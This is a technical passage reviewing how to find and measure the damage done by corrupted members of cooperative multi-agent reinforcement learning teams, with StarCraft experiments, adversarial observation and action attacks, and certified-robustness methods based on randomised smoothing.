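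Greedy selection's advantage also shrinks when the adversary has only partial control. In one test, 72 of 144 Battle members followed the adversary's policy 30% of the time. The return was 40.3 with greedy selection, −77.1 with the best-connected members and −151.6 with learned selection.

### Why the best-connected member may not be the most damaging

In the Battle test, the members that matter most are on the front line, where the fighting is. The members with the most connections stand in the middle of the crowd, because two members count as connected if they can see each other. With 8 of 64 members corrupted, choosing them by number of connections did slightly less damage on average than choosing them at random.

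A count of connections doesn't measure what passes through them. A machine that joins two halves of a network may have only two links, fewer than almost any other machine, yet losing it would split the network. The Taxi result shows that the count has some value as a guide, but a tester should treat it as one easily computed guess among several.

The learned value V can be used to measure a member's own contribution, which is the drop in that member's V when it is corrupted and everyone else is healthy. In Battle, the drop was largest for the members on the side facing the enemy. In Taxi, it was largest near the centre of the map, where most ride requests arise.

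The effect on others is the drop in a healthy member's V when one teammate is corrupted. In Battle, V fell most for members in the same row as the corrupted one, because a row attacks together. In Taxi, V fell most for the cabs to the left, because they had to drive towards the centre and the corrupted cab blocked their way. V hardly fell for cabs already in the centre.

Both maps describe members at the start of the game, and the teams share one value function, so the differences between members come from their positions. "Member 17 is critical" may mean that whoever starts in the front row is critical. If so, and if starting positions change between episodes, an operator who puts extra monitoring on robot 17 will be watching the wrong robot whenever another one starts there.

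The way the method uses the effect on others is also a problem, because in the published formulas ξ depends on how many members are corrupted but not on which ones. Every set of 18 out of 144 gives the same ξ, so two sets can differ in predicted damage only through the corrupted members' own penalties. The predicted worst set is then the 18 members with the largest individual drops at that ξ, which a tester could find by sorting. The method would not single out two members who do serious harm only together.

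This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation that learned selection does better because it models how members affect each other, and with its clear lead over greedy selection in the 144-member team with 18 corrupted. Perhaps the code calculates ξ separately for each member's neighbourhood, which would also explain why the effects in the maps depend on where the corrupted member stands. Until that is clear, a tester should also directly check pairs of members that could cover for each other.

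### Cheaper searches for small teams

**Exhaustive search** is the best choice when there is enough compute time, because it tests every set of members. Removal tests need only enough episodes per set for a reliable average, while corruption tests also require training an adversary for each set. If each adversary takes 1.6 hours to train and ten train in parallel, testing all 45 pairs in a team of ten takes about seven hours. In a team of 27, testing all pairs takes 56 hours, and testing all sets of four takes 117 days.

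A tester can extend this by screening every set with a crude failure, such as random actions, and training adversaries only for the dozen sets that do the most harm. The ICML comparison offers indirect evidence about this shortcut, because the researchers used PIANO to score sets by the harm they did when acting at random. The sets it selected did more damage than randomly chosen sets in all six Battle tasks, but with 18 of 144 members corrupted, they lowered the return only to 671, compared with 505 for learned selection. Screening helps, but it can miss the members that would do the most harm under an adversary's control.

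**Counterfactual importance** measures how much the expected team return would fall if one member acted differently while the others did the same as before. For member i in state s, it is

cᵢ(s) = Q(s, a) − min over a′ᵢ of Q(s, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where Q now estimates the return of the whole team, a is the normal joint action and a₋ᵢ is the part of it chosen by the other members. (Some certification methods use a similar importance factor to weight members.) In a StarCraft battle of eight marines against eight, a unit has at most 14 actions, so scoring everyone takes 112 evaluations per step. This makes a good first screening, but it considers one member at a time and therefore misses pairs that cover for each other.

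The estimate must also stay accurate when members act badly, and estimates learned during training often don't. Zhou and Liu trained a new estimate with Sarsa, an algorithm that learns the value of what a team actually does, while the team took occasional random actions. They tested it on a team of three stalkers and five zealots trained with VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the members' values. Attacking one member reduced the win rate to 6% when the attack used the new estimate, compared with 42% when it used the team's own. The difference was smaller for QMIX teams, and QMIX's own estimate worked slightly better in the test with eight marines and one altered member.

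**Evolutionary search** looks for the worst members and their worst actions together. At every step of the game, Zhou and Liu's method starts with 400 random candidates. Each candidate lists some members and an action for each. The method makes a new candidate by adding half the difference between two candidates to a third and mixing the result with an existing one. The new candidate replaces the existing one if the Sarsa estimate predicts a lower team return. After the search, a gradient attack alters the selected members' observations, by at most 0.1 per number, to push those members towards the chosen actions.

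A single marine has 112 possibilities, fewer than the 400 candidates, so checking them all would be faster and exact. Two marines have 5,488 possibilities, which is still manageable. An evolutionary search starts to make sense with four marines, which have about 2.7 million.

Zhou and Liu ran it on StarCraft teams of five to nine members. The table gives QMIX win rates over 32 episodes with one altered member at each step:

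| Team | Random member, any wrong action | Random member, action chosen to harm the team | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines | 90% | 77% | 84% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots | 65% | 87% | 52% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots | 65% | 65% | 32% |
| 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | 61% | 48% | 35% |

The middle column is the fairest comparison, since both attacks there are meant to harm the team and only the evolutionary search chooses its victim. The attackers were also trained differently, so not all of the gap is due to the choice of member. Choosing the victim seems to matter most in mixed teams. For the marines, who all do the same job, it brought no visible gain with one altered member, although with two the team's win rate was 29% when the victims were chosen and 52% when they were not. With 32 episodes, the standard error is up to 9 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

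This search can pick a new victim at every step, so it finds moments when the team is vulnerable rather than the robot that most needs protection. *Adversarial Attacks on Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models in Continuous Action Space* extends the idea to members with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and its critical members also change over time. To find a fixed set, a tester can count which members the search picks most often, then train an adversary to control them for a whole episode.

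When members have continuous actions, gradients can also speed up the search for the most critical ones. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* starts with a yes-or-no choice for each member and a fixed number of victims. Because this is hard to optimise, the method replaces those choices with weights between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights and the false observations together, and then keeps only the members with the largest weights. A learned model of the environment predicts whether the next state will be close to a known failure, and even a rough model worked. The researchers report that this reduced reward by up to 80% more than their other versions of the attack. Because the method looks only one step ahead, it could still miss a member whose bad actions take longer to do harm.

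| Method | When it is affordable | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Removing one to three members from a small team; corrupting one or two out of about ten | No set of the tested size, but a weak attack can understate the damage |
| Counterfactual importance | As a first screening, if a good estimate of team return is available | Members that are harmful only together |
| Evolutionary search | Small teams with three or more victims at once | The worst set, if the search settles too early or the estimate is wrong |
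| Damage predicted from ordinary play | Teams of 50 or more | Harmful combinations, and situations absent from the recordings |

### When the search finds nothing

Finding a set of members whose failure badly hurts the team is solid evidence of a weakness once the result is repeated in new episodes. A search that finds no such set is much weaker evidence of robustness, because it may have missed the worst set or trained too weak an adversary, and it covers only the tested number of failures and starting states.

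If a search finds no weakness in a team, a tester can check the search by planting one. In a copy of the simulator, the tester picks two members at random and makes the episode fail whenever both are corrupted. If the search misses this pair with the same settings and computing time it had on the real team, its failure to find anything there is very little evidence that the team is robust. The planted weakness should involve at least two members, since almost any method will find one that shows up in a single member.

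## Measuring the damage a few corrupted members can do

Once a tester has chosen which members to corrupt, the next job is to find out how badly the team does when they behave as harmfully as possible. This takes two measurements. In one, an adversary controls the chosen members outright. In the other, it can only alter what they observe, and their own networks still pick the actions. A full test runs like this:

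1. Freeze every policy and record the normal return over a fixed set of starting states and random seeds.
2. Replay the same starts with the chosen members removed, then idle, then acting at random. None of these runs needs any training.
3. Train an adversarial policy to control the chosen members, restarting several times, and keep the lowest return found in steps 2 and 3.
4. Give control back to the members' own networks and search for altered observations, within the budget, that make them do similar harm.
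5. Rerun the worst cases with new seeds.

The share of the damage that altered observations can reach is then

[J(normal) − J(altered observations)] / [J(normal) − J(full control)],

where J is the expected team return. The share can't truly exceed 100% if both attacks reach the same members, because an adversary in full control could copy whatever a deceived member does. A measured share above 100% means that the adversarial policy in step 3 needs more training.

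### One stalker in 2020

Lin and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on a StarCraft team of two stalkers and three zealots, trained with QMIX, against an identical enemy team. They picked one stalker in advance as the victim and altered only its observations, which cut the team's win rate from 98.9% (99.8% in the paper's results table) to 0% and its return from 20 to 9.4. The return stayed above zero because a losing team still earns reward for the damage it deals.

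Before touching the observations, they controlled the stalker directly, for 500 games with each method:

| How the stalker's action is chosen | Return | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| By its own policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest value according to QMIX's team estimate | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest value according to the stalker's own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| By a learned adversarial policy | 9.39 | 0% |
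| By a learned policy that avoids actions hard to induce | 9.35 | 0% |

They then used altered observations to steer the stalker toward the actions in the last row. This lowered the return by 10.62, which is 99.7% of the 10.65 drop under direct control.

The alteration averaged 8.3 in L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes over the 96 numbers the stalker observes, each between −1 and 1. Spread evenly, that is less than 0.09 per number, but the same total could move four numbers from one end of their range to the other, so the average alone doesn't show whether a monitor would notice the alteration.

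The learned policy was the best attack under full control, but not when the attacker could make only small changes. When each number could change by at most 0.1, steering the stalker toward the action its own network rated worst left the team winning 2% of games, while steering it toward the learned policy's actions left the team winning 83%. With a limit of 0.5 or more, both approaches brought the win rate down to 1% or less. The researchers suggest that an action is hard to induce when the network rates it far below its normal choice. That can't fully explain this result, since the worst-rated action is the one furthest below the normal choice. A tester who tried only the learned policy at the 0.1 limit would have reported a fairly robust team.

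The headline result is also open to question, because the table shows that random actions already caused 84% of the drop in return and nearly all of the drop in win rate. A stalker that took the actions its own network rated worst walked out of sight and hid until its team had lost, which is close to being removed from the team. A stalker following the learned policy also hid, then approached the enemy near the end, and usually backed away and died. Occasionally it lured a teammate along.

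Lin and colleagues did not test the team with the stalker missing. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, disabled one random member of QMIX teams in the same scenario, and those teams won no games. They were different trained teams, and the missing member wasn't always a stalker, but loss alone seems to be enough to reduce the win rate to 0%. The fall to 0% under corruption is therefore weak evidence that corruption does more harm than loss.

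### Why one wrong action does little

A member usually recovers from a single wrong action, because its policy chooses the next action based on the new situation. Many wrong actions are also nearly as good as the right one. For example, a marine that shoots the second-weakest enemy instead of the weakest still does damage.

Suppose an attacker in the two-button task pushes the second robot back one cell during its six-step walk. The robot arrives on step 8 instead of step 6, and the return falls from 6 to 4. If the attacker instead pushes the robot back each time it is about to arrive, eight pushes keep it off the button for all 20 steps, and the return falls to −14. If the eight pushes came on randomly chosen steps, the robot would still arrive in 31% of games.

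A learned adversarial policy can find such a sequence because it trains on the return of the whole episode. It can take a step that does no harm now if that leads to more harm later. A rule that picks the worst-looking action on each step can't plan like this, though it may do well by luck. In the stalker test, planning lowered the return by only about 1.2 points more than the step-by-step rule did, because the rule also led the stalker away from the fight.

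### Observations, actions and rewards

*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applied three attacks to QMIX and MAPPO teams. The observation attack takes one gradient step, changing each number by 0.05 to make the normal action look worse, apparently for every member. The action attack trains one member as a "traitor" that sees only its own observations. The reward attack happens during training and flips the sign of the highest 10% of rewards in each episode. The cells show win rates over 32 games:

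| Team | No attack | Altered observations | Traitor | Flipped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots, QMIX | 96.9% | 9.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots, MAPPO | 100% | 65.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 marines, QMIX | 100% | 0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| 11 marines, MAPPO | 100% | 31.3% | 0% | 0% |

Unlike the other columns, the last one measures the effect of corrupting the training process. Flipping the largest rewards punished the teams for hurting the enemy, so they learned to run away and killed almost nobody. This result should be reported separately from the corruption curve of a finished team.

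The paper's text says that altered observations brought win rates below 15%, but this is true only of the QMIX teams. The MAPPO teams did much better, and the reason is unclear. They may be less sensitive to small changes, but the attack was also weak, because it took a single gradient step and didn't plan which wrong action would matter. Lin and colleagues found that a similar one-step attack left their team winning 28.7% of games, more than when the stalker acted at random. Better searches reduced its win rate to zero.

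The paper also credits QMIX with better robustness to the traitor because its marines won 6.3% of their games, or two out of 32. A team with a true win rate of 6.3% would win none of 32 games about 13% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Steering the rest of the team

A corrupted member can do more than withhold its work if its teammates react to it. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits these reactions. The adversary controls one member and can change what the others observe only through that member's actions.

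The controlled member trains on its ordinary adversarial reward plus a bonus for influence. A second learning agent proposes a harmful action for each teammate, and a network trained on the team's behaviour predicts what the teammates will do next. The bonus grows as the predicted actions come closer to the harmful ones:

reward = harm to the team + λ × influence on teammates.

Mutual information, a standard measure of influence, is high whenever the adversary's action and a teammate's action predict each other. Because the teammates' policies are frozen and the adversary's isn't, the adversary can raise the score most easily by adapting its actions to theirs. Rewarding mutual information often produced a weaker attack than using no bonus at all, so Li and colleagues kept only the part that reflects the adversary's effect on its teammates.

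Their attack did more damage than any of four earlier methods in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six tasks were StarCraft battles, and six were simulated robots in which each joint was a separate team member. In a battle of ten marines against eleven, the adversary controlled one marine, and the other nine split into two groups because they reacted sensibly to its misleading behavior. One group met the whole enemy army while the other was still on its way, the survivors spread their shots over several enemies, and the team lost.

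The researchers also ran the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. Over ten trials per method, it scored 5.43 points higher on average than the best alternative, a statistically significant gain. It was the only attack that drew a healthy robot away from the group to join the adversary. But the score measures the distance between all the robots, including the adversary, so the adversary can raise it just by driving off alone, as it did under the other attacks. Measuring only the distances among the nine healthy robots would show the adversary's influence on them more clearly. A run with the tenth robot switched off would show what the other nine do without it.

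### Attacking the members who help

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that targets the way good teams respond when a member gets into trouble. The attack overrides one random member's action for a single step. For the next three steps, it overrides the members predicted to respond most, so that nobody can shield or heal the first victim. This happens once or twice per game, for a total of four or eight steps.

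To predict which members will respond to the initial disruption, the attack calculates how each member's preferences would shift if the value networks made one learning update to compensate for it. This measure is indirect because a frozen team doesn't learn during a game. A forecasting model selects when to attack, favouring steps with the largest predicted drop in the estimated team return.

The researchers tested teams with different training on six StarCraft scenarios, with five seeds each. The single-member attack in this table comes from earlier work and uses an evolved collection of attackers:

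| Team's training | No attack | Random attack | Single-member attack | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Against random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| Against the single-member attack | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Against Wolfpack | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Win rates varied widely between scenarios. Under Wolfpack, ordinary QMIX won 84% of games with three stalkers against three zealots, but only 10% with a ten-member team that includes a healer. That fits the idea that the attack exploits teammates helping each other, although a team of eight marines with no healer won only 11%.

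Wolfpack also controls more members at once. With three responding members, one attack overrides up to 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 actions, while an attack on one member at a time would override four over the same steps. Some of the gap in the first row may come from overriding more actions.

The component tests are better evidence for the strategy itself. The attack did less damage when it targeted the members nearest the first victim instead of the predicted responders, and also when its timing was random.

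Training against the Wolfpack attack raised the team's win rate under that attack from 39.4% to 93.4% without lowering normal performance. It also gave the best average result against the attacks the team hadn't trained on. In the replays, the other members had learned to cover for those under attack.

### How much access the attacker needs

These attacks differ greatly in what the attacker must know and control:

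| Attack | Needed to prepare it | Needed during the game |
|---|---|---|
| Altered observations, Lin and colleagues | Practice runs with the frozen team | The victim's network, and the ability to read and alter what it sees |
| Minority influence | A simulator with the frozen team, the full state and the rewards | Control of one member, using only its own observations |
| Wolfpack | The team's value networks and past games | The full state, and control of several members' actions |
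| Misalign | About 1,000 steps of recorded observations | The ability to read and alter observations |
| Hadamard | The number of members, and the size and limits of their observations | The ability to alter observations without reading them |

The last two attacks, Misalign and Hadamard, come from *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which studies what an attacker can do without seeing the team's actions, rewards or networks. Misalign trains a network to predict each member's observation from everyone else's. It then alters the observations, within the budget, to make these predictions as wrong as possible, so that the members disagree about what they see. Hadamard adds a fixed pattern of increases and decreases to each member's observation. The patterns are mutually perpendicular, so they push the members' observations in unrelated directions.

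The study covers 22 tasks: ten versions of Level-Based Foraging, six of a robot warehouse and six StarCraft scenarios. It compares both attacks against random noise, an attacker that has the team's networks, and an attacker that learns to imitate the team from recorded observations and actions.

In six of the ten foraging tasks, at least one of the new attacks matched or beat the imitation attack, which uses more information. In two StarCraft scenarios, Misalign came close to the attacker with full access. Hadamard usually beat random noise, but not by much in three of the StarCraft scenarios.

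Misalign was less effective under partial observability. When foragers could see only one square around them, their observations had little in common, so the prediction network had little to learn from, and Hadamard did at least as well. At a budget of 0.5 on the smaller grid, Misalign made episodes 193% longer when foragers saw everything, 72% longer when they saw two squares, and 12% longer when they saw one. Foragers that see less may already use most of the time allowed, which would leave less room for delay. Still, the results give some support to the idea that limited views restrict what an attacker can exploit.

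The extra time may not show up in the return. A foraging team that eventually collects all the food may earn the same undiscounted total however long it takes. A tester should therefore report episode length alongside the return, particularly where longer episodes use more fuel or battery power.

The results provide less evidence about corrupting only a few members, because the main comparisons alter everyone's observations. Misalign stayed strong when it altered the observations of at least half the team. It targets the members whose observations are easiest to predict from the others'. Adding this selection rule to Hadamard lowered returns by a further 6% to 12% of the normal return on average, depending on the type of task.

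An evaluator should use their full access to the team, because the worst case doesn't depend on who is likely to find it. Unrealistic access is a problem only when someone reads the result as a forecast. For example, Wolfpack's 39.4% does not mean that an outsider with a radio transmitter would beat the team 60% of the time. It is more dangerous to assume that a team is safe because an attacker who can't read observations failed to hurt it, since that shows very little about an attacker who can.

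### Has anyone compared removal and corruption of the same members?

None of these studies removes particular members from a trained team and then corrupts those same members. The 2026 study by Lee and colleagues comes closest, testing the same training methods with random members disabled and under several attacks.

Its own attack divides the team into two groups. It blanks out the parts of each member's observation that carry the most information about the other group, and it replaces actions in the smaller group with those least related to what the other group is doing. In the two battles the researchers examined, this meant retreating. In the three smallest teams, the smaller group has one member, and the published settings imply that the attack replaces that member's action on every step. In the three larger teams, the attack can replace the actions of up to four members, on about a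 quarter of steps.

The table gives win rates for ordinary QMIX:

| Team | Normal | One random member disabled | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 96.0% | 0% | 38.8% | 0% |
| 3 stalkers | 99.2% | 5.2% | 66.7% | 6.2% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots | 97.6% | 0% | 39.2% | 3.1% |
| 8 marines | 92.8% | 13.3% | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| 9 mixed units | 98.8% | 80.8% | 52.7% | 18.8% |
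| 10 units with a healer | 98.6% | 51.0% | 29.5% | 0% |

For the three smallest teams, losing a random member did far more damage than the Wolfpack attack. The usual rule that corruption can do at least as much damage as removal doesn't apply here, because an attack that lasts only four or eight steps can't reproduce the effect of a member missing for the whole game.

Corruption did clearly more harm than removal only in the two largest teams, where the attacks affected several members and the removal affected one. With two random members disabled, the ten-unit team won 1% of games, close to the 0% it won under the interaction-breaking attack. The nine-unit team won 35.4% with two disabled, well above the 18.8% it won under that attack.

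The mismatch was even starker for teams trained against Wolfpack. With two stalkers and three zealots, they won 92.7% of games under Wolfpack but 7.3% with one member disabled. A team can therefore withstand a sophisticated attack and still fail when one member is missing.

*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* offers a hint in the other direction. Ten marines normally beat eleven enemies almost every time, but a team of ten loyal marines and one traitor won at most 6.3% of the time. The traitor's behaviour may not explain the whole difference, because the ten loyal marines had trained as part of a team of eleven, while the winning ten had trained as a team of ten.

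With one of eight marines disabled, ordinary QMIX won 13.3% of games, while teams trained against the interaction-breaking attack won 87%. Seven marines can evidently beat eight, so ordinary QMIX's drop in wins came mostly from lost coordination. The same could be true of the ten loyal marines, but checking this would require a run with the traitor's place left empty.

For a fixed set of members, the missing comparison would split the damage in two:

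J(normal) − J(corrupted) = [J(normal) − J(removed)] + [J(removed) − J(corrupted)].

The first bracket is the loss from doing without these members, and the second is the harm they do by staying. When two of the nine scouts report the opposite of the truth, the loss is 1.3 percentage points and the harm is 11.5.

Without this split, nobody can tell how much a detection system would help, because ignoring a corrupted member recovers roughly the second part of the damage at best. For the scouts, this would be most of the damage. For ordinary QMIX with two stalkers and three zealots, it would be almost nothing, because losing a random member already means losing every game, and the designers should first train the team to cope with losing members. The same applies to defences in which members form beliefs about who is corrupted.

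To make the comparison fair, the tester should remove the same members for the same steps from the same starting states.

### When a high score only means a weak search

A team can earn a high return under attack because it is robust or because the attack is weak. Teams of three marines trained against a one-step gradient attack on observations won 96.3% of games under that attack but 1% under the interaction-breaking attack. Across the six scenarios, teams trained against the Wolfpack attack won 0% to 26% of games under the interaction-breaking attack.

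These collapses show that a claim such as "robust to action attacks" should specify how many members and steps the attack covered. Because the budgets differ so much, the collapses don't prove that the earlier searches were bad.

Damage measured with attacks that rely on QMIX's own value estimates is especially doubtful, because those estimates are unreliable for bad actions. In their 2026 replays, Lee and colleagues often saw members under such attacks moving back and forth instead of doing anything consistently harmful. Wolfpack also uses these estimates to choose its actions, so even its 39.4% may understate the damage that the same number of overridden actions could do.

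Separately trained teams can also perform quite differently under nominally the same attack. Ordinary QMIX with the ten-unit team won 10.4% of games under Wolfpack in the 2025 study and 29.5% in the 2026 one. With three stalkers, it won 84.4% in 2025 and 66.7% in 2026. Training length differed between the two studies, and the spread between seeds was large in both. A 20-point gap between figures from different papers is therefore poor evidence that one team is more robust than another, so a tester comparing two teams should run the same attacks on both.

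## Certifying a team against small changes to what its members see

A failed attack is weak evidence that a team is robust, because a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can push performance below a stated limit. The true worst case lies between the certified return and the lowest return any attack has reached. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) presented the first certificate for cooperative teams. It covers small changes to every member's observations and builds on randomised smoothing, a technique for single networks.

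### Randomised smoothing for one member

A neural policy can switch actions abruptly when its input changes slightly. Smoothing makes the switch gradual. The member copies its observation many times, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs its network on all the copies and takes the action that comes up most often.

Suppose a robot in the two-button task chooses "left" on 90% of its noisy copies and "stay" on the other 10%. An attacker who shifts the observation also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud overlaps the old one, so most copies still lead to "left". If an action has probability p before the attack, an alteration of size d cannot push it below

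Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse. With σ = 0.1, an alteration of size 0.05 can at worst lower "left" from 90% to 78% and raise "stay" from 10% to 22%. The two actions can tie only when the alteration reaches the size

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)] = 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.128.

Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common action, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the second most common. Within this radius, the smoothed action stays the same, whatever network is used.

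The size of an alteration is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Lin and colleagues attacked a stalker that observes 96 numbers. A radius of 0.128 would let an attacker change one of those numbers by 0.128, or all of them by 0.013 each. The alterations in Lin and colleagues' attack had an average L2 norm of at least 0.85, more than six times that radius.

The proof covers only the smoothed policy, which acts on noisy input and needs thousands of network runs for each decision. It holds only with a chosen confidence, 1 − α, because the probabilities are estimated from samples. Sampling also limits the radius. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.01, even a unanimous vote proves only that the action's true probability is above 99.95%, which gives a radius of 3.3σ. A much larger radius requires more noise, which usually makes the policy worse.

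### What changes with a team

A team's joint radius is the smallest of its members' radii. If four members have radii of 0.13, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.02, their joint action is safe only while no member's observation changes by more than 0.02.

A team could instead vote on the joint action, but the votes spread over more options as the team grows. If each of four members independently picks its favourite action on 90% of copies, all four do so at once on only 66%. With two actions per member and σ = 0.1, the radius for the whole team's combined observations is 0.093. Voting separately for each member gives a radius of 0.128 per member, or 0.256 combined.

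Errors also accumulate. Four members over 50 steps need 200 certificates. If each has up to a 1% chance of being wrong, up to two are wrong on average, and the chance of at least one error is as high as 87% if the errors are independent. The simplest remedy is to divide α by the number of tests. Mu and colleagues consider this too conservative, but with 10,000 copies it reduces the radius only slightly. For an action that wins 90% of the copies, dividing α by 200 shrinks the radius from 0.124 to 0.122, and dividing it by a million shrinks it to 0.119.

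A changed action may also have no effect on the team return. Suppose a robot has to go three cells up and three cells right, in any order. "Up" and "right" may each be chosen on about half the copies, so the radius is close to zero, but the robot reaches its button on step 6 either way. A certificate for actions would rate this robot as fragile even though the return stays the same.

### The first method for teams

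Mu and colleagues certify the members' actions in each state as follows:

1. Add independent noise to every member's observation 10,000 times and record what each member does.
2. Test whether each member's commonest action has a true probability of at least one half. The test produces a p-value, which is small when the evidence is strong.
3. Multiply the p-value by the member's importance. This is the estimated team return for its current action minus the average estimate over all its actions, weighted by how often the smoothed policy picks them.
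4. Decide which members pass, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most kα/N, where k is its rank, and passes every member up to that rank.
5. Compute a radius for each member that passes, and report the smallest.

A second algorithm certifies the return. It plays the game forward in a simulator, using the most common action of each member that passes a similar test. When a member fails the test, the algorithm tries both its most common and second most common actions and plays out each resulting game. The lowest return among these games is the certified return, and the smallest radius found during the search is the budget.

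In the two-button task, suppose the second robot fails the test once, leaving both "right" and "stay" as possible actions. If it stays, it reaches its button on step 7 instead of step 6, and the return drops from 6 to 5, which becomes the certified return. One such uncertain choice on each of 20 steps would produce about a million games. To save time, the algorithm abandons a game once its running total exceeds the lowest complete return found so far. This shortcut is valid only if rewards are never negative, so it would not work for the two-button task, where most steps subtract a point.

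The researchers tested teams trained with QMIX and VDN on two small games. In Checkers, two members collect good items and avoid bad ones. In Switch, four members have to take turns in a corridor one cell wide. Each cell gives the radius, then the certified return and the return under a gradient attack:

| Noise σ | VDN, Checkers | QMIX, Checkers | VDN, Switch | QMIX, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
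| 0.03 | 0.0117: 79.84 / 79.84 | 0.0144: 19.96 / 19.96 | 0.0147: 19.4 / 19.4 | 0.0173: −20 / −20 |
| 0.06 | 0.0221: 79.84 / 79.84 | 0.0369: 19.96 / 19.96 | 0.284 (probable misprint): 14.4 / 19.4 | 0.0233: −20 / −20 |
| 0.1 | 0.0309: 79.84 / 79.84 | 0.0384: 19.96 / 19.96 | 0.036: 14 / 14.4 | 0.038: −20 / −20 |

In Checkers, the certified return equals the return under attack, so the certificate is as tight as possible. If the proof holds, no attack within the radius could lower the return further.

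For VDN on Switch at σ = 0.06, the worst case could be from 14.4 to 19.4. The gap may reflect a loose certificate or a weak attack. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) found in *Breaking the Barrier* that ordinary gradient attacks badly understate how much damage smoothed single agents can suffer. In the video game Freeway, such an attack lowered their agent's score only from 34 to 32, while an attack that took the smoothing noise into account lowered it to 6.6.

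The radius of 0.284 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.0284. It is far larger than the neighbouring values, and the method could hardly have produced it, since at σ = 0.06 even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies gives a radius of only about 0.2.

The guarantee for QMIX on Switch is valid but useless. It proves that no small alteration can push the return below −20, but the team already gets −20 under attack. The table omits the return without an attack, but the figure is −20 at every noise level, so the most likely explanation is that this team never learned the game. Its radius is still larger than VDN's at σ = 0.03 and σ = 0.1, so a tester who compared only radii would usually rank QMIX higher.

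### Weak points in the proof

The reported radius leaves out members that fail the test. Suppose three members have radii of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09, and a fourth fails. By the paper's definition, the joint radius is the smallest of the four, which is zero. The algorithm returns 0.09 because it takes the minimum only over members that passed. The accompanying theorem covers only those members, so it isn't false, but it would be false to say that the whole team is certified to 0.09. Removing the weakest member can also raise the reported radius. A tester should state how many members passed at each step, or use zero for the ones that failed.

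Multiplying p-values by importance is harder to defend. If the most common action's true probability is below one half, a p-value of 0.01 or less occurs at most 1% of the time, but the product has no such guarantee. Doubling every reward in the game doubles every importance factor, so a change of units can turn a pass into a fail. Importance can also be zero or negative, when the estimates rate a member's current action no better than its average action. The product is then at most zero, and the member passes even without evidence.

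The weighting also works against its stated purpose. Mu and colleagues say the result ignores the radii of members with low impact, but a small product counts as a pass, so unimportant members pass more easily and important ones are more likely to fail and drop out of the radius. The weighting makes more sense in the search for the lowest return, because it concentrates the branching on members whose choices matter. It still depends on accurate importance estimates, and the researchers warn that such estimates are unreliable when members behave badly.

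Tests can be validly weighted if the weights average one and don't depend on the data being tested. But even with valid weights, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits only the expected share of false passes, and a single false pass at a decisive moment can invalidate a certified return. Dividing α by the total number of tests avoids these problems and reduces the radius by a few per cent.

The search as printed also has a gap. When a member fails the test, the algorithm adds the probabilities of its two most common actions and computes a radius from the sum. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The first two total 75%, which gives a radius of 0.067 at σ = 0.1. A change of that size could lower the pair's total to 50% and raise the third action to 50%. The third action would then win or tie, but the search never tries it. To rule this out, the pair must keep a combined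 probability of at least two thirds, which cuts the radius to 0.024.

Memory raises a different problem, because the algorithm adds noise to the current observation, while a member with a recurrent network also carries forward information from earlier ones. An attacker could alter the first ten observations without changing any action and still leave the member's memory in a state that the certificate for the eleventh step does not cover. This problem matters most under partial observability.

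### Certifying the total reward directly

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid certifying individual actions. Their agent adds noise to each observation once and acts on the result, without a vote. If the agent reaches some total reward with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any attack it still does so with probability at least

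Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

B, the budget for the whole episode, is the square root of the sum of the squared sizes of all the alterations. The formula resembles the one for a single decision, but the proof is harder because an attacker can watch how the agent reacts to the first noisy observation before choosing how to alter the second. Kumar and colleagues prove that this flexibility does not worsen the limit. They also construct a game in which an attack reaches this limit, so no better general formula exists.

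The paper leaves teams to future work, but its proof seems to extend to them. The proof treats the agent and its environment as one system that receives noisy observations, so a tester could combine all the members' observations into one list and apply the formula to the team. The limit would cover any choice of victims, any division of the budget among them, and members with memory. It would also need only one confidence statement instead of hundreds.

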